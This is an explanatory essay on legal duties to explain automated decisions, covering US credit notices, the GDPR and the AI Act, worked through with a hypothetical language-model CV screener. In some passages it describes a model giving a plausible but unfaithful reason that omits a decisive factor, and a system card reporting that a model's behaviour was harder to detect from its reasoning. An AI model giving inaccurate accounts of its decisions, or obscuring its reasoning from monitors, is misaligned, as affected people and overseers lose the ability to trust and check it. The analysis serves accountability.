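American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she did not reach the required score is not specific enough. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so the law in effect requires explanations to be faithful.

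These notices can still be very brief. According to the regulation's official commentary, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would remain if the regulator withdrew its guidance on how the duty applies to algorithms.

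### A rejected job application

Suppose a European employer uses a language model to score CVs for a warehouse job from 0 to 100, and software automatically rejects everyone below 60. One applicant scores 54. Her CV mentions a two-year break to care for a child. If that line is deleted, her score rises to 66. If a forklift licence is added instead, it rises to 61. (These numbers are invented.)

Recital 71 of the GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of the automated decisions it covers. Rejections might still be covered if a recruiter approves them. In 2023, the CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* by the law firm Arthur Cox. A CV score could count as one for the same reason. If the recruiter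 reads every CV and treats the score as one consideration among many, the applicant would have to turn to Article 86 of the AI Act.

The employer could offer her a written reason, word scores or the model's documentation. The table shows how far each would meet the duties described above. For comparison, it includes the American credit rule, applied as if she had sought a loan.

| Duty | Word scores | Written reason | Documentation of the model |
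|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: explain the automated decision to her | Useful evidence, but someone must put it into plain language | Suitable if it describes what the system actually did | Not enough, because it does not cover her case |
| Article 86: explain the system's role and the decision's main elements | Do not show what the recruiter did | Suitable if it covers both the system and the recruiter | May describe the system's role, but not her decision |
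| Article 13: inform the employer | May help the employer interpret an output | May help the employer interpret an output | The main requirement |
| US credit notice: give specific reasons | May help the lender identify the reasons | Suitable if the reasons are the real ones | Not enough |

A written reason is the easiest explanation to produce, but also the easiest to get wrong. If the employer asks the same language model why it rejected her, the model may give a respectable-sounding reason such as "insufficient relevant experience". But removing the childcare break from her CV raised her score by 12 points, even though her experience stayed the same. The reason leaves out something that decided the result, as written reasoning often did in the tests with planted hints. Before sending her a reason, the employer should therefore test it by editing the CV and checking how the score changes.

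Even a true explanation can leave out the most important fact. The employer could tell her, correctly, that she would have passed with a forklift licence. She would probably accept this and never learn that the childcare break had also been decisive, a fact that might support a discrimination complaint. The CJEU requires that people be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". By that standard, mentioning only the licence would not be enough.

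Documentation can reveal problems that one applicant's explanation cannot. Her explanation might show that the break lowered her score, but only a comparison of many CVs can show whether the screener regularly marks down parents. Goodman and Flaxman describe a related problem in a simulation of lending, where everyone had a 95% chance of repaying but the lender approved only people it was confident had more than a 90% chance. When a minority made up less than 30% of the population, the lender refused all its members because it had too little data on them to be confident. A list of influential features for one refused borrower might not reveal this.

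The employer also has to keep records. If it replaces the model in March, it may be unable to reconstruct a rejection from January unless it has kept the CV, the instructions to the model and the output, and can still run the old version. Article 13 requires instructions on collecting and storing a system's logs where relevant, but this duty does not apply to CV screeners until December 2027.

### What assistants and their developers disclose

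People who ask a chatbot to summarise a report are not subject to a decision of this kind, so neither Article 22 nor Article 86 entitles them to an explanation. However, since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, although those whose systems were on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026. The European Commission describes these duties as "intended to foster trust", but knowing that an answer came from a machine does not help anyone judge whether it is right.

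Developers disclose further information through their products and publications:

| Disclosure | What it concerns | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is dealing with AI | The system | That no person is answering |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | One output | Some of the steps, though it may omit decisive ones |
| Links to sources | One output | Evidence for checking the answer, whether or not the model relied on it |
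| System card | The whole model | Results of the developer's tests, known risks and safeguards |

Reasoning summaries and links come with an answer, so they can help a user decide what to do with it. But the model's written reasoning may already be an unfaithful account of its computation, and a summary of that reasoning is even less direct. Links are more useful for checking an answer, as the experiment with the chatbot Theta showed.

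A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model, usually when releasing it. It is closer to the documentation that Article 13 requires than to an explanation of a decision. Developers can use system cards to disclose facts that no single answer would reveal. For example, OpenAI used one to report that GPT-6 Astra's behaviour was harder to detect from its reasoning than an earlier model's.

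An employer that builds its CV screener on a general-purpose model could give a rejected applicant the model's system card, but she would learn almost nothing from it about her rejection. The developer wrote the card without knowing what instructions the employer would give the model. If the employer told the model to prefer candidates without employment gaps, the reason for her low score is in those instructions, and only the employer can disclose them.
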